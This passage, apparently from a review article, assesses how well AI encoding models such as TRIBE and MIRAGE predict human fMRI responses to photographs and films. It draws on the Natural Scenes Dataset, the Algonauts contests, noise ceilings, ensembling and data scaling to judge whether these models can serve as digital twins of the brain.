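*NeuroWorld* (2026) describes a hybrid that builds on the encoding approach. The model represents the brain as a state that the film acts on, so each new state depends on both the previous state and the stimulus. *NeuroWorld* criticizes TRIBE for using later moments in a film to predict brain responses to earlier ones. Unlike TRIBE, the model has a state that evolves over time, but it learns from data how that state changes, so it does not explain the changes in terms of neurons and synapses.

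### A perfect predictor that cannot act

Suppose a model could perfectly predict one person's brain recordings for any film or speech, but produced no behavior. It would count as a sensory twin under the roadmap's definition. D'Angelo and colleagues would presumably reject it because it doesn't copy the brain's structure, and it would not satisfy Wang, Triebkorn and colleagues because it could not simulate a treatment.

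Muzy's verdict would depend on what "perfect" means. A model that only reaches the noise ceiling needs no information about the brain's current state, so it would not qualify. A model that predicts exactly what the scanner will record on a particular viewing would need information about the state of the person's brain when the film began, and would have to track changes that the film did not cause. It could do that only by taking in measurements as they arrived, which Muzy requires. Its inability to act would not disqualify it, because Muzy accepts twins that only observe.

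Action may not be a clear dividing line. A perfect predictor would also predict activity in the areas that control speech and movement. If the recordings were detailed enough, a separate decoder might infer from this predicted activity what the person was about to say. Someone would then have to supply the other speaker's reply, because the model cannot predict how the world would respond.

An encoding model could replace some experiments but not others. A linguist who wanted to know which of two sentences produces a stronger response in a person's language areas could use the model instead of scanning the person. But a surgeon who wanted to know the effects of removing part of the temporal lobe would learn nothing from it, and would do better with a simulation of the brain's workings, even a much less accurate one.

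## How well responses to still images are predicted

The visual cortex's response to a photograph should be the easiest thing for a digital twin of the human brain to predict. A photograph has no motion or sound, and researchers can show it several times to measure the noise in the responses. They also have more data for this task than for almost any other.

### The Natural Scenes Dataset

Much of that data comes from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which researchers at the University of Minnesota recorded from eight adults. Each person spent 30 to 40 sessions in a 7-tesla scanner, which has a magnet more than twice as strong as that of a common 3-tesla machine. The voxels measure 1.8 millimeters on a side.

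Each photograph stayed on the screen for three seconds, followed by a one-second gap. The plan was for each participant to see 10,000 photographs three times each. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports that each participant actually saw 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 22,000 to 30,000 trials. Completing 30,000 trials takes about 33 hours.

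All eight people shared 1,000 of the photographs, and each had up to 9,000 more that nobody else saw, according to *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026). That makes about 73,000 photographs in total. Not everyone completed 40 sessions, so all eight people saw only 515 of the photographs three times, according to *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026).

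According to *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps*, the participants also had to keep their eyes on the center of the screen and report whether they had seen each picture at any earlier point in the experiment. This task gave them a reason to pay attention, but it means that the recordings reflect memory and decision-making as well as vision.

### The Algonauts contests

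The Algonauts Project runs contests in predicting brain responses. The organizers publish some stimuli and the responses they evoked, then release more stimuli but keep the responses to them secret. Teams submit predictions, which are ranked on a public leaderboard. The 2019, 2021 and 2023 contests were about vision, and the 2025 contest, which TRIBE won, used films.

*The Algonauts Project* (Cichy, Roig and colleagues, 2019) used very few images: 92 silhouettes and 118 photographs of objects for training, and 78 photographs for testing. Teams had to predict which pictures would evoke similar patterns of activity in early visual cortex and in inferior temporal cortex, a later area that responds to objects. They did not have to predict the responses of individual voxels. The 78 test pictures make 3,003 pairs. For each pair, the organizers measured how much the two patterns of brain activity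 differed, and each team did the same with its model's activations. The score was the squared rank correlation between the two lists of differences, as a percentage of the noise ceiling.

The AlexNet baseline scored 7.4%, and the winners, Agustin Lage Castellanos and Federico De Martino of Maastricht University, scored 26.9%. But teams could submit up to 250 times and watch their rank change. Lage Castellanos told Frijns, in *Agustin Lage Castellanos invited to present at the Algonauts Project Workshop*, that the contest became an "obsession". With that many attempts, a team can tune its model to the 78 test pictures.

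Cichy and colleagues therefore scored the entries again on a hidden set of pictures. The winners' score fell to 12.9%, slightly behind another team's 13.3%. The organizers considered the risk of overfitting under control because AlexNet also fell, to 4.5%, and the winners still scored almost three times as high. In early visual cortex, though, the winning model dropped from 33% to 10% while AlexNet fell only from 6.6% to 4.6%, so some of the winners' original score was probably due to overfitting.

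The 2021 contest moved to video. *The Algonauts Project 2021 Challenge* (2021) recorded ten people's brain responses to 1,102 three-second clips of everyday events and withheld the responses to 102 of them. This time the score was a correlation divided by the highest correlation possible given the noise. *Effective Ensemble of Deep Neural Networks Predicts Neural Responses to Naturalistic Videos* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reached 0.711 in nine visual regions and 0.373 across the whole brain. Squaring these gives roughly 50% and 14% of the explainable variance. The method combined networks that analyzed the images, motion, edges and sound, weighting them differently for each region.

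Adding the soundtrack raised the score in the nine regions from 0.697 to 0.704, even though the participants never heard it. Yang and colleagues suggest that some visual areas may anticipate what a scene would sound like. A more mundane explanation is that sounds such as crowd noise provide extra evidence of people on screen, whom the visual networks had only partly detected.

In 2023 the contest switched to NSD, with up to 9,841 training photographs per person and 159 to 395 for testing. Gifford, Lahner and colleagues (2023), in *The Algonauts Project 2023 Challenge*, used the following score:

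score = 100 × mean over v of ( R_v² / NC_v )

Here *R_v* is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses at vertex *v*, and *NC_v* is that vertex's noise ceiling. The score is therefore the average percentage of explainable variance that a model accounts for across the vertices that responded most strongly to pictures.

| Contest | Test stimuli | What the score measures | AlexNet | Best entry |
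|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 78 photographs of objects | Similarity between pictures, as share of ceiling | 7.4% | 26.9% |
| 2021, nine regions | 102 short clips | Correlation, relative to ceiling | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 2021, whole brain | 102 short clips | Correlation, relative to ceiling | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 2023 | 159 to 395 photographs per person | Variance at each vertex, as share of ceiling | 40.5% | 70.8% |

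Much of the apparent improvement in the table, from 27% to 71%, comes from better data and a less strict comparison. AlexNet, the same network in both rows, rose from 7% to 40%. In 2019 the organizers compared its activations with the brain data directly, and in 2023 they fitted a regression using thousands of photographs per person.

### How close the best models come to the ceiling

The winning entry in 2023 scored 70.8, well ahead of the other leading entries, which finished close together. Hossein Adeli's transformer came second with 63.5 (Kriegeskorte Lab, 2023), and the model described in *Aligned with LLM* (2024) came sixth with 60.2.

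The winning team scored highest partly because it gave its model more than the current photograph. The inputs also included the preceding 32 frames of the experiment, the person's button presses and reaction times, when the person had last seen the photograph, and the time since the session began. The team also averaged many models. With the same averaging but only the current photograph as input, it scored 61.4, which would have placed it somewhere between second and fifth.

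Extra inputs help because the noise ceiling is calculated by treating everything unrelated to the current picture as noise. In areas that deal with hearing and movement, the ceiling was almost zero, but the full model's predictions correlated at about 0.15 with the responses to single showings. The preceding pictures contributed more than the button presses. The picture shown six or seven places earlier was more informative than the one or two just before the current picture. The winners proposed that the brain replays old pictures at regular intervals, but they found no sign of this in BOLD5000, a dataset without a memory task.

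For a model that predicts the response to one picture at a time, the relevant figure is therefore about 61% of the explainable variance. A model of what someone sees over several minutes could fairly be credited with some of the other ten percentage points, but not with the part that came from button presses.

The average hides large differences between areas. Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues found 78% in V1 but 53% in V4. *Aligned with LLM* also reports better predictions in lower visual areas such as V1. In the 2021 contest, Yang and colleagues had their lowest scores in the superior temporal sulcus and in a region that responds to places.

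V1's high score is less informative than it looks, because networks with very different training do about equally well there. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained hundreds of networks to sort photographs into between 2 and 64 broad groups. They tested whether pictures that evoked similar activity in a network also did so in the brain. In early visual cortex, networks with random weights scored nearly as well as trained ones. Whatever their weights, these networks detect small local patterns and pool them over neighboring positions, which resembles what early visual areas do.

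In higher areas, training mattered, but its details made little difference. Networks trained to distinguish as few as eight groups of pictures matched or beat the same architecture trained on 1,000 categories. In V1, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* found that the ranking of trained and untrained networks changes with how researchers normalize the data. A good score on NSD therefore does little to identify which network processes pictures the way the visual cortex does.

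### Artificial images and the same eight people

Certain features usually occur together in photographs, so networks that rely on different features can still make nearly the same predictions. To separate these features, Gifford and colleagues showed the eight NSD participants 284 artificial images in one additional session. This set, NSD-synthetic, contains 112 spiral gratings, 64 patches of colored noise and 40 single words. The rest include upside-down, faded and scrambled photographs, line drawings made from photographs, and eight ordinary scenes in gray.

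The researchers trained a linear model on AlexNet features of the original photographs. They tested it on new photographs from NSD and then, without further training, on the artificial images. Both scores were the share of explainable variance that the model explained, compared only at vertices with a noise ceiling above 30%.

The model explained a smaller share of the variance for the artificial images than for the photographs, in both low- and high-level visual areas. Noise can't explain the drop, because the scores were divided by the noise ceiling and the artificial images produced a cleaner signal than the photographs. In the published version, Gifford and colleagues add that the failures grew larger as the test data got further from the training data.

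They also compared two pairs of networks. The first pair was AlexNet and a vision transformer, a more modern design. The second was ResNet-50 and MoCo, which have the same architecture but were trained differently. ResNet-50 is task-supervised: it learned to classify images from labels that people had assigned. MoCo is self-supervised and learned, without labels, to recognize when two altered images came from the same original.

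| Networks | Tested on new photographs | Tested on artificial images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and vision transformer | AlexNet better in lower areas, transformer in higher ones, by up to 10 percentage points | Transformer better in both, by up to 25 points |
| ResNet-50 and MoCo | MoCo better in lower areas, ResNet-50 in higher ones, by up to 5 points | MoCo better in both, by up to 10 points |

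A researcher using only photographs would have concluded that each network suits a different part of the visual cortex. The artificial images showed that one network in each pair was clearly better. These differences are the largest anywhere on the map of the cortex, so the typical difference is smaller.

Gifford and colleagues conclude that self-supervised networks are more robust models of visual cortex than task-supervised ones. Their comparison of ResNet-50 with MoCo is well controlled, but it covers only one pair of networks, and the transformer that did so well against AlexNet was also trained with labels. The result supports the use of out-of-distribution tests more strongly than it supports the claim that labels are harmful.

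NSD-synthetic is most informative about V1 to V4, because gratings and noise barely activate the higher visual areas. The sessions also differed in how long images were on screen (two seconds for the artificial images rather than three) and in the tasks people did. Gifford and colleagues scored the models by correlation so that a general change in the strength of responses would not lower their scores.

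### Why photographs from one source flatter a model

Every photograph in NSD comes from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that Microsoft assembled to train computer vision systems. COCO's labels cover only 80 object categories. Holding back some photographs for testing keeps a model from scoring well by memorizing individual pictures, but the test pictures have the same mix of streets, kitchens and sports fields as the training pictures.

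Ridge regression makes this a problem even when the features are good. Suppose a voxel responds only to straight edges. The feature extractor has one feature for edges and another for buildings, each with a variance of 1, and across COCO photographs the two have a correlation of 0.8. To keep things simple, say there is no noise and the penalty λ equals the number of training photographs. The correct weights would be 1 for edges and 0 for buildings. But ridge regression penalizes large weights, so it spreads the work over both features and arrives at

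prediction = 0.40 × edges + 0.24 × buildings

This prediction explains 95% of the voxel's variance on new COCO photographs, so the mistake is hard to see there. It explains 74% on images in which edges and buildings vary independently. A very heavy penalty would lower these figures to 92% and 61%. Researchers usually choose λ by testing on more photographs from the same source, which would not reveal the mistake.

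If the extractor had no feature for edges, the building feature alone would still explain 64% of the variance in COCO, a respectable score by the standards of the 2023 contest. On gratings, which contain no buildings, the prediction would be the same for every image, so it would explain none of the variance.

### What pooling datasets gains

One remedy is to train on more varied pictures than any one volunteer could view. In *MOSAIC*, Lahner, Deb and colleagues (2025) combined NSD with seven other datasets, for a total of 430,007 brain responses to 162,839 different stimuli. They processed all the recordings with the same software, since differences in processing could otherwise look like differences between brains. They also filtered the pictures to keep near-duplicates from appearing in both the training and the test data, which is a risk when several datasets draw on the same photo collections.

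MOSAIC lists 93 participants, but some people took part in more than one study, so it includes 77 individuals. The data are also unevenly spread. Two datasets supply 60 of the 93 participants, according to *fmri mosaic CNN8 multihead subAll verticesVisual*, Brain Encoding Response Generator's documentation for an encoding model trained on the full collection. That model has the same shared-core design as TRIBE and the mouse models.

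The clearest gains so far are in decoding, the reverse of encoding, which identifies the picture from brain activity. Lahner and colleagues found that training on more varied pictures made decoding more accurate and more stable. Khajehnejad, Tronti and colleagues (2026), in *Many Brains, One Geometry*, then tested whether a decoder could work on a dataset it hadn't been trained on. They left out one dataset and trained on a growing number of the others.

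For all seven datasets that Khajehnejad and colleagues tested this way, the decoder with the most training data did better than the one with the least. The number of times it ranked the right picture in its top ten was 92% higher for NSD and 61% higher for BOLD5000, but only 11% higher for one of the smaller datasets. These gains are relative to a low starting point. They acknowledge that some added datasets lowered accuracy, and that the experiment can't separate the benefit of variety from that of quantity because adding datasets also added data.

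Better decoding doesn't automatically mean a better twin, because a decoder can identify the right picture while ignoring every voxel that is hard to interpret, whereas an encoding model has to predict the responses of all of them. Pooling data across people improved the first TRIBE encoding model only slightly. Pooling across datasets should help more if its main effect is to reduce the chance correlations found in any one photo collection, and a test on NSD-synthetic would be a good way to find out.

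### How much of the visual cortex a twin would cover

The noise ceiling for a single showing of a photograph is about 20% to 60%, so a model that explains 61% of the explainable variance accounts for roughly 12% to 37% of the total variance in responses to single showings. Most of the remaining variance does not recur from one showing to the next. The model therefore approximates a person's average response over many showings, but predicts the response to any particular showing poorly.

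The model fails to predict the remaining 39% of the explainable variance, which comes from responses that recur each time the person sees the picture. The shortfall is much smaller in V1 than in V4.

The best current models could defensibly be called digital twins of early visual cortex for everyday photographs, as long as this isn't taken to mean that they compute their answers the way the cortex does. Calling them digital twins of human visual cortex in general would not be defensible, because models trained on NSD are less accurate for gratings, scrambled scenes and isolated words. Vision scientists have long relied on such images to separate explanations that are hard to tell apart using photographs.

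## How well responses to films are predicted

Responses to films are harder to predict than responses to photographs because the viewer follows speech and a plot as well as the picture, and because the slow blood responses to successive moments overlap. Meta's TRIBE won the main public test of film models, the 2025 Algonauts contest, which drew 263 teams.

### The recordings and the rules

The recordings come from CNeuroMod, a project in Montreal that scans a handful of people for an exceptionally long time. Six people took part, and the contest used data from four of them. Gifford, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge*, describe almost 80 hours of viewing per person:

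- 55 hours of *Friends*, seasons 1 to 6, for training
- 10 hours of *The Bourne Supremacy*, *Hidden Figures*, *The Wolf of Wall Street* and the BBC nature documentary *Life*, also for training
- 10 hours of *Friends*, season 7, for testing on a familiar series
- 2 hours of six unfamiliar films, for the final test

The scanner took an image every 1.49 seconds. The organizers averaged the voxels into 1,000 parcels, which raises the scores compared with scoring single voxels. They computed an encoding score for each parcel over a whole film, then averaged the scores over parcels, films and people.

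Teams had six months to practice on season 7, with unlimited submissions. Only the unfamiliar films counted toward the result. The organizers revealed these films in the last week and allowed ten submissions. This left much less room for overfitting than in the 2019 contest, which allowed teams up to 250 attempts.

TRIBE won with a score of 0.2146. The next three teams scored 0.2096, 0.2094 and 0.2085, and the organizers' own linear model scored 0.09. TRIBE's scores for the four individual viewers ranged from 0.172 to 0.238, a gap about ten times as large as the one between first and fourth place.

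### What a correlation of 0.21 means

In a parcel with a correlation of 0.21, the model explains 0.21², or about 4%, of the variance in the recording. But parcels can differ widely even when their mean correlation is 0.21. If a third of them score 0.50 and the rest 0.07, the mean is still 0.21, but the model explains 25% of the variance in the first group and almost none in the second.

The real scores also vary widely. Eren, Kucukahmetler and Scherf (2025), in *Multimodal Recurrent Ensembles for Predicting Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies (Algonauts 2025)*, report a correlation of 0.63 for their best parcel, averaged over the four people, which is equivalent to 40% of the variance. The nearest competitor's best parcel scored 0.60. TRIBE did best in auditory and language areas. For the second-placed team, Schad, Dixit and colleagues (2025), the worst-predicted areas included the temporal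 pole, limbic areas and parts of a network involved in social behavior and emotion. In *VIBE*, they suggest that activity there may depend on the viewer's memories and interpretation, which no model can work out from the film. The scanner's signal is also poor in some of these areas, so the low scores may not be due to the models.

To separate the two explanations, d'Ascoli and colleagues estimated a noise ceiling from *Hidden Figures* and *Life*, which each person had watched twice. If ρ is the correlation between a parcel's two recordings of the same film, the best correlation any model could reach is

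r_max = √( 2ρ / (1 + ρ) )

On average, TRIBE reached 0.54 of this maximum. Because 0.54 is a ratio of correlations, it has to be squared to give the share of explainable variance, which is 29% rather than the 54% that d'Ascoli and colleagues report.

The formula gives the ceiling for the average of two viewings, but the ceiling for a single viewing is lower, at √ρ. If the team divided scores from single viewings by the two-viewing ceiling, TRIBE's true share could be higher, nearer half.

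D'Ascoli and colleagues did not estimate a ceiling for the six unfamiliar films. TRIBE's correlation fell from about 0.31 on held-out training material to 0.21 on these films. If the ceiling was similar for both, the share of explainable variance that TRIBE predicted would have roughly halved, to between 15% and 25%. The share for photographs was about 61%, but that figure covered only the parts of the cortex that respond most strongly to pictures.

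| What people watched | Type | TRIBE's score |
|---|---|---|
| *Friends*, season 7 | Series used in training | 0.320 |
| *Pulp Fiction* | Live-action feature | 0.260 |
| *Princess Mononoke* | Animated feature | 0.245 |
| *Passe-partout* | French-language show | 0.232 |
| *World of Tomorrow* | Stick-figure cartoon | 0.192 |
| *Planet Earth* | Nature documentary | 0.189 |
| *The Pawnshop* | Silent, black-and-white Chaplin film | 0.169 |

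TRIBE's score was a third lower on unfamiliar films than on *Friends*. The score of the organizers' linear model, the weaker of the two, fell by more than half, from 0.20 to 0.09.

Unfamiliarity does not fully explain the order of the films. The training data included a nature documentary, yet *Planet Earth* scored lower than a French-language show. Torrico Villanueva, Tu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Predicting Brain Responses To Natural Movies With Multimodal LLMs* when they held out films from training. Their model scored 0.252 on *Hidden Figures* but 0.192 on *Life*, which has a narrator but no human characters. Perhaps nature documentaries evoke weaker or less consistent responses, which would also lower their ceiling.

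The Chaplin film has no dialogue, but most models were designed to take a transcript as input. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues first gave their language model a dummy transcript made of time stamps. When they switched to a model without language features, their average score on the film rose from 0.175 to 0.180, higher than TRIBE's. They had also changed the training films, so removing the language features may not account for the entire increase.

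### Different designs with nearly the same score

The leading teams all ran the films through pretrained AI models for pictures, sound and language, then trained a smaller network to predict brain activity from the models' activations. The type of smaller network varied widely between teams.

TRIBE used a transformer. Schad and colleagues used two, one to combine the inputs at each moment and one to relate different moments. Eren and colleagues used a recurrent network, which processes a film step by step and carries forward a summary of the earlier steps. They also tried a transformer but dropped it because it didn't meaningfully improve the results.

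Torrico Villanueva and colleagues, who came fourth, used only linear steps after extracting the features. Their model compresses the features from each of five AI models to 192 numbers per scan, takes a weighted sum over a window of 45 scans (67 seconds), adds up the five results and applies a linear readout. Training takes less than two minutes on one graphics processor. A single model of this kind scored 0.203 on the unfamiliar films, while Gokce and colleagues report 0.196 for a single TRIBE model.

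| Place | Entry | Network trained on brain data | Models averaged | *Friends*, season 7 | Unfamiliar films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TRIBE | Transformer | 1,000 | 0.320 | 0.2146 |
| 2 | Schad and colleagues | Two transformers | 20 | 0.320 | 0.2096 |
| 3 | Eren and colleagues | Recurrent | 100 | 0.313 | 0.2094 |
| 4 | Torrico Villanueva and colleagues | Linear | Best 5 of 49 for each parcel | 0.288 | 0.2085 |

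The success of a linear model is surprising, because removing the transformer from TRIBE cut its score from 0.31 to 0.23. The linear model's long time window may explain its success. On season 6 of *Friends*, it scored 0.200 with no window, 0.282 with a window of nine scans and 0.304 with a window of 45. Much of the transformer's advantage could therefore come from the long stretch of film it uses rather than from its nonlinearity. The linear model that TRIBE v2 beat had a window of only nine scans. The teams used different features, so comparisons between their models are only suggestive. A long window may also have raised scores by helping the models fit the slow drift in the contest data.

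Scotti and Tripathy (2025), in *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners*, conclude that "architecture didn't really matter". Both were on the fourth-placed team, which used a simple model, so they had an interest in this conclusion, but the final scores support it. The results for *Friends* support it less clearly, since the linear entry was 0.03 behind the leaders there. The organizers' linear model did badly on everything, so the choice of features and time window did matter, and architecture mattered little among teams that had got both right.

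Schad and colleagues also found that letting their model use later moments in the film raised its score by about 0.002. They suggest the gain occurs because viewers anticipate what comes next. A simpler explanation is that later frames help the model identify what is on screen now.

### How averaging decided the order

With such similar scores, the order depended mostly on ensembling, which means averaging the predictions of many models. The 20 models in Schad and colleagues' ensemble differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Each model's predictions combine a pattern that all 20 have learned with quirks of its own, and averaging cancels much of the quirks. If the quirks are independent of one another and of the recordings, an ensemble of *M* models scores

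r_M = r_∞ / √(1 + k/M)

where *r_∞* is the score of an infinitely large ensemble and *k* is the variance of one model's quirks divided by the variance of the shared pattern. Averaging 20 models raised Schad and colleagues' score on season 7 from about 0.311 to 0.3225. This implies that *k* is about 0.08 and *r_∞* about 0.323, so another 980 models would add less than 0.001. Schad and colleagues likewise saw only marginal gains beyond 20.

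TRIBE's 1,000 models were more varied. They took features from different layers, measured error differently and blanked out inputs at different rates during training, so their mistakes were probably less alike. Averaging them raised the score on the unfamiliar films from 0.196 to 0.215, a gain twice as large as the gap between first and fifth place.

The variety of TRIBE's models is a more likely explanation for its win than the way it weighted them, which is the explanation Scotti and Tripathy favor. For each parcel, TRIBE weighted each model in proportion to exp(*r*/0.3), where *r* is the model's validation score. This formula treats good and mediocre models almost equally, giving a model that scores 0.35 only 18% more weight than one that scores 0.30. When Schad and colleagues weighted their own models by correlation, the result was no better than a plain average.

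Two teams improved their scores too late to count. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues reached 0.2117, enough for second place, by averaging the best 20 models for each parcel instead of the best five. Schad and colleagues reached 0.2125 after fixing bugs and reusing their best techniques from the final phase. Neither score would have beaten TRIBE's. But an hour or two of extra averaging could change the order, which is discouraging for anyone who hoped the contest would identify the design most like a brain.

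### What more scanning would buy

Meta's case for scaling up depends on accuracy continuing to rise with more data. D'Ascoli and colleagues report that TRIBE v2's accuracy on the CNeuroMod data grows log-linearly with the hours of training data per person, "without any plateau". They had described the first TRIBE's curve similarly, but Scotti and Tripathy called that earlier curve "sub-linear and plateauing".

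Both descriptions could be true of the same curve. Under log-linear growth, each doubling of the data adds the same amount to the score:

r(h) = r(h₀) + b log₂(h / h₀)

Here *h* is the number of hours per person, *h₀* is the starting number and *b* is the gain per doubling. The relationship is a straight line with no plateau when plotted against the logarithm of the hours, but it curves and appears to flatten when plotted against the hours themselves. The test for a real plateau is whether the line stays straight on the logarithmic plot.

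Even if it does, each further gain soon requires much more data. For example, a model that scores 0.31 after 64 hours per person and gains 0.02 with every doubling would need 128 hours per person to reach 0.33 and 256 to reach 0.35 (numbers chosen for illustration).

| Hours per person | Score | Extra hours for the last 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.31 | |
| 128 | 0.33 | 64 |
| 256 | 0.35 | 128 |
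| 512 | 0.37 | 256 |
| 1,024 | 0.39 | 512 |

Raising prediction accuracy from 0.31 to 0.39 takes another 960 hours per person, or 3,840 hours for four people. At one two-hour session a week, that would take each volunteer more than nine years. The Stanford project plans to average 140 hours per person, about twice what TRIBE v2 had from each CNeuroMod participant.

The line must eventually flatten, because the noise ceiling limits the score. The NeuroAI roadmap fitted S-shaped curves to animal recordings, and when plotted this way, those curves are nearly straight in the middle before they flatten. TRIBE v2 could be in the middle part of such a curve.

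Meta's curve also measures accuracy on held-out material from the same collection, which is mostly *Friends*, so it does not show how much another hundred hours of a sitcom would improve predictions of responses to a silent film. A smaller amount of more varied material might improve them more.

### MIRAGE and the limits of predicting an average

MIRAGE, the model from Schrimpf's lab that takes its features from a single AI model for video, sound and text, has since beaten TRIBE on the same six films. A single MIRAGE model scored 0.217, slightly more than TRIBE's ensemble of 1,000 models, and an ensemble of 15 scored 0.227. The contest site now accepts unlimited submissions, so it is a less strict test today than it was in the final week of the contest.

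Gokce and colleagues' results also suggest that architecture matters. With the same features, a ridge regression scored 0.134 on the unfamiliar films and a transformer scored 0.195. The remaining gain, to 0.217, came from letting the model learn how much to use each of the feature extractor's 48 layers. For vision, it relied almost entirely on layers 25 to 30.

The same paper reports a score of only 0.116 for TRIBE v2, but the comparison isn't fair because Gokce and colleagues used the model's readout for a typical viewer, without fitting it to the four people. They describe the result as a lower bound.

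MIRAGE's predictions are noticeably smoother than the recordings. Gokce and colleagues attribute this to training on squared error with noisy data. If a parcel's response to a scene is 3 on one viewing and 1 on another, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 2, even if the response is never 2. The encoding score does not penalize this smoothing. *MultiFlow* (2026) criticizes the leading contest entries for all predicting a single response in this way. It instead generates brain activity from the film, using a method from AI image generation. For a digital twin, this could matter more than raising the correlation by another 0.01, since a model that outputs only averages cannot show how much a person's responses vary.

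### Where the viewer is looking

Brain responses to the same scene can vary because two people may look at different faces, so their eyes send different information to the brain. The volunteers in the Natural Scenes Dataset had to look at the center of the screen, but people normally move their eyes when they watch a film. Where they look is easy to measure, but TRIBE doesn't have this information.

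In *Neural network-based encoding in free-viewing fMRI with gaze-aware models*, Gözükara, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) added eye tracking to a linear encoding model of the brain's visual regions. They used recordings of 13 people who watched a German-dubbed version of *Forrest Gump*, about two hours long, while moving their eyes freely. An image classifier converted each frame into a grid of 7 by 16 positions, with 1,472 features at each position. A conventional model uses the whole grid and needs 164,864 weights per voxel. The gaze-aware model uses only the features at the position where the person was looking, so it needs 1,472 weights per voxel.

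The gaze-aware model predicted brain activity as well as the conventional one with 112 times fewer weights. Having fewer weights is useful when scanner time is short, because the model needs less data to fit. The gaze-aware model helped most for people whose eyes moved more. Nobody has yet shown that adding gaze would raise the scores of a model like TRIBE or MIRAGE.

A model that needs a record of someone's eye movements as input cannot predict their response to a film they have not seen, unless another model first predicts where they will look.

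## Whether a model can stand in for a person or an experiment

An encoding model could stand in for the average person, for a particular person, or for an experiment that nobody has run. Each use needs its own evidence. A researcher choosing between two film clips for a scanning study only needs to know the average response. A doctor planning a treatment needs a model of the patient. A researcher who hopes to skip the scan needs a model that correctly predicts results nobody has measured yet.

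### Predicting the average person

The evidence is strongest for the average person. D'Ascoli and colleagues ran TRIBE v2 on the films and stories from the four studies they kept for testing, then correlated its predictions with the average response of each study's participants. They also correlated each participant's scan with the average of everyone else's. In every study, the model's predictions correlated more strongly with the group average than most individual scans did. The gap was widest on the Human Connectome Project data, where the model's correlation was near 0.4, about twice that of the median participant.

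A model can represent a group better than the group's own members do. For example, suppose a brain region responds to four scenes as shown below, and the four people whose responses are shown are typical of a much larger group with the same average.

| | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Scene 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Ben | −1 | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| Carla | 3 | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| David | −1 | 3 | 1 | −3 |
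| Average | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

On average, the first two scenes raise activity and the last two lower it. Each person's responses differ from this average by twice the size of the shared effect, so they correlate with the average at only 0.45. A model that perfectly predicted the average, shown in the bottom row, would therefore correlate at only 0.45 with each person, and it would contain no information about how Anna differs from Ben.

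The median participant is therefore an easy benchmark to beat. A correlation of 0.2 means that this person's scan shares about 4% of its variance with the group average, while TRIBE v2's prediction explains about 16% of that average. Noise can't account for much of the other 84%. If people's quirks and the scanner noise are independent, they make up only about a tenth of the variance in an average of 176 people. Most of what the model misses is therefore a response that people have in common. (These figures are rough, because the correlations are averages over brain regions that differ a lot.)

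RABBiT, the small speech model from Moussa and Toneva, also predicted group responses to spoken stories better than the listeners' responses predicted one another. They note that agreement between listeners shows how reliable the data are and is not a strict upper limit on a model's score.

D'Ascoli and colleagues suggest using TRIBE v2 to pilot studies of films and stories. This seems reasonable because a pilot only has to identify material likely to produce a strong response in most people, and the researchers will scan real volunteers afterward.

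### Predicting a particular person

The same prediction does much worse for an individual. Multiplying the two correlations, 0.4 and 0.2, gives a rough estimate of 0.08 for its correlation with the median participant's own scan. Much of the gap comes from noise, which no model could predict, but some of it reflects stable differences between people.

To capture those differences, d'Ascoli and colleagues fine-tuned TRIBE v2 on up to an hour of recordings from each participant. Scores rose significantly in every study, reaching two to four times those of a linear model trained from scratch on the same person. That ratio mostly reflects the value of pretraining. The improvement over TRIBE v2's predictions before fine-tuning is more relevant to individual differences, but fine-tuning changed all the model's weights, so it could also have adapted the model to the new study's scanner or type of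 film.

To work out how much of the individual difference a model captures, researchers would have to split the variance of a person's recording into three parts:

total = shared with other people + personal but repeatable + noise

If the shares are 4%, 16% and 80%, and fine-tuning raises the explained variance from 2% to 6%, the model explains three times as much as before. But even if the entire 4-point gain is personal, the model has captured only a quarter of the 16% that makes this brain different from others. Measuring the real shares requires showing people the same film twice, as for a noise ceiling. The comparison with a linear model doesn't measure them, so the fraction of the personal share that TRIBE v2 captures is unknown. A simpler check would be to predict Ben's scans with the model fine-tuned on Anna. If that worked as well as using Ben's own model, the model would have learned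 nothing personal from fine-tuning.

RABBiT provides better evidence that a model can learn something personal from a short recording, because its design separates the two kinds of response:

predicted response = shared part + personal deviation

For a new person, RABBiT starts with the shared part plus the average deviation of the people it was trained on. Moussa and Toneva then adjusted only the deviation, which meant fitting about 115,000 weights, compared with about 200 million for an ordinary ridge regression. They tested this on a story of about 50 minutes, using 5 to 40 minutes for calibration. RABBiT beat ridge regression at every calibration length.

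The improvement was largest in higher-order language regions, where listeners differ most from one another, and smaller in early auditory regions, where they respond alike. Calibration that only corrected for the scanner would not obviously produce this pattern. *A Multimodal Sequence-to-Sequence Model for Cross-Subject Prediction of Brain Responses* (2025) also supports combining shared and personal parts. Its model did better with a shared representation of the stimulus and a separate readout for each person than with everything shared or nothing shared.

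A more practical test is to replace some of a person's scans with simulated ones and measure how well a decoder still works. Benchetrit, Careil and colleagues (2026) did this with image decoders in *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation*. They used data from four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, each with about ten hours of scans in the full training set. With TRIBE v2's simulated responses to other photographs added, a linear decoder trained on about seven hours of real data did as well as one trained on the full ten, and five hours of real data were enough to reach 90% of that performance.

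Simulated scans were useful as a supplement to a person's data but were a poor replacement for it. A linear decoder trained only on simulated scans performed at chance on the Natural Scenes Dataset and slightly above chance on BOLD5000. A deeper network did better than chance on both. Benchetrit and colleagues at Meta point out that the simulated responses lack the individual's anatomy and idiosyncrasies. Another cause is probably that TRIBE v2 learned from videos, while the test used still images.

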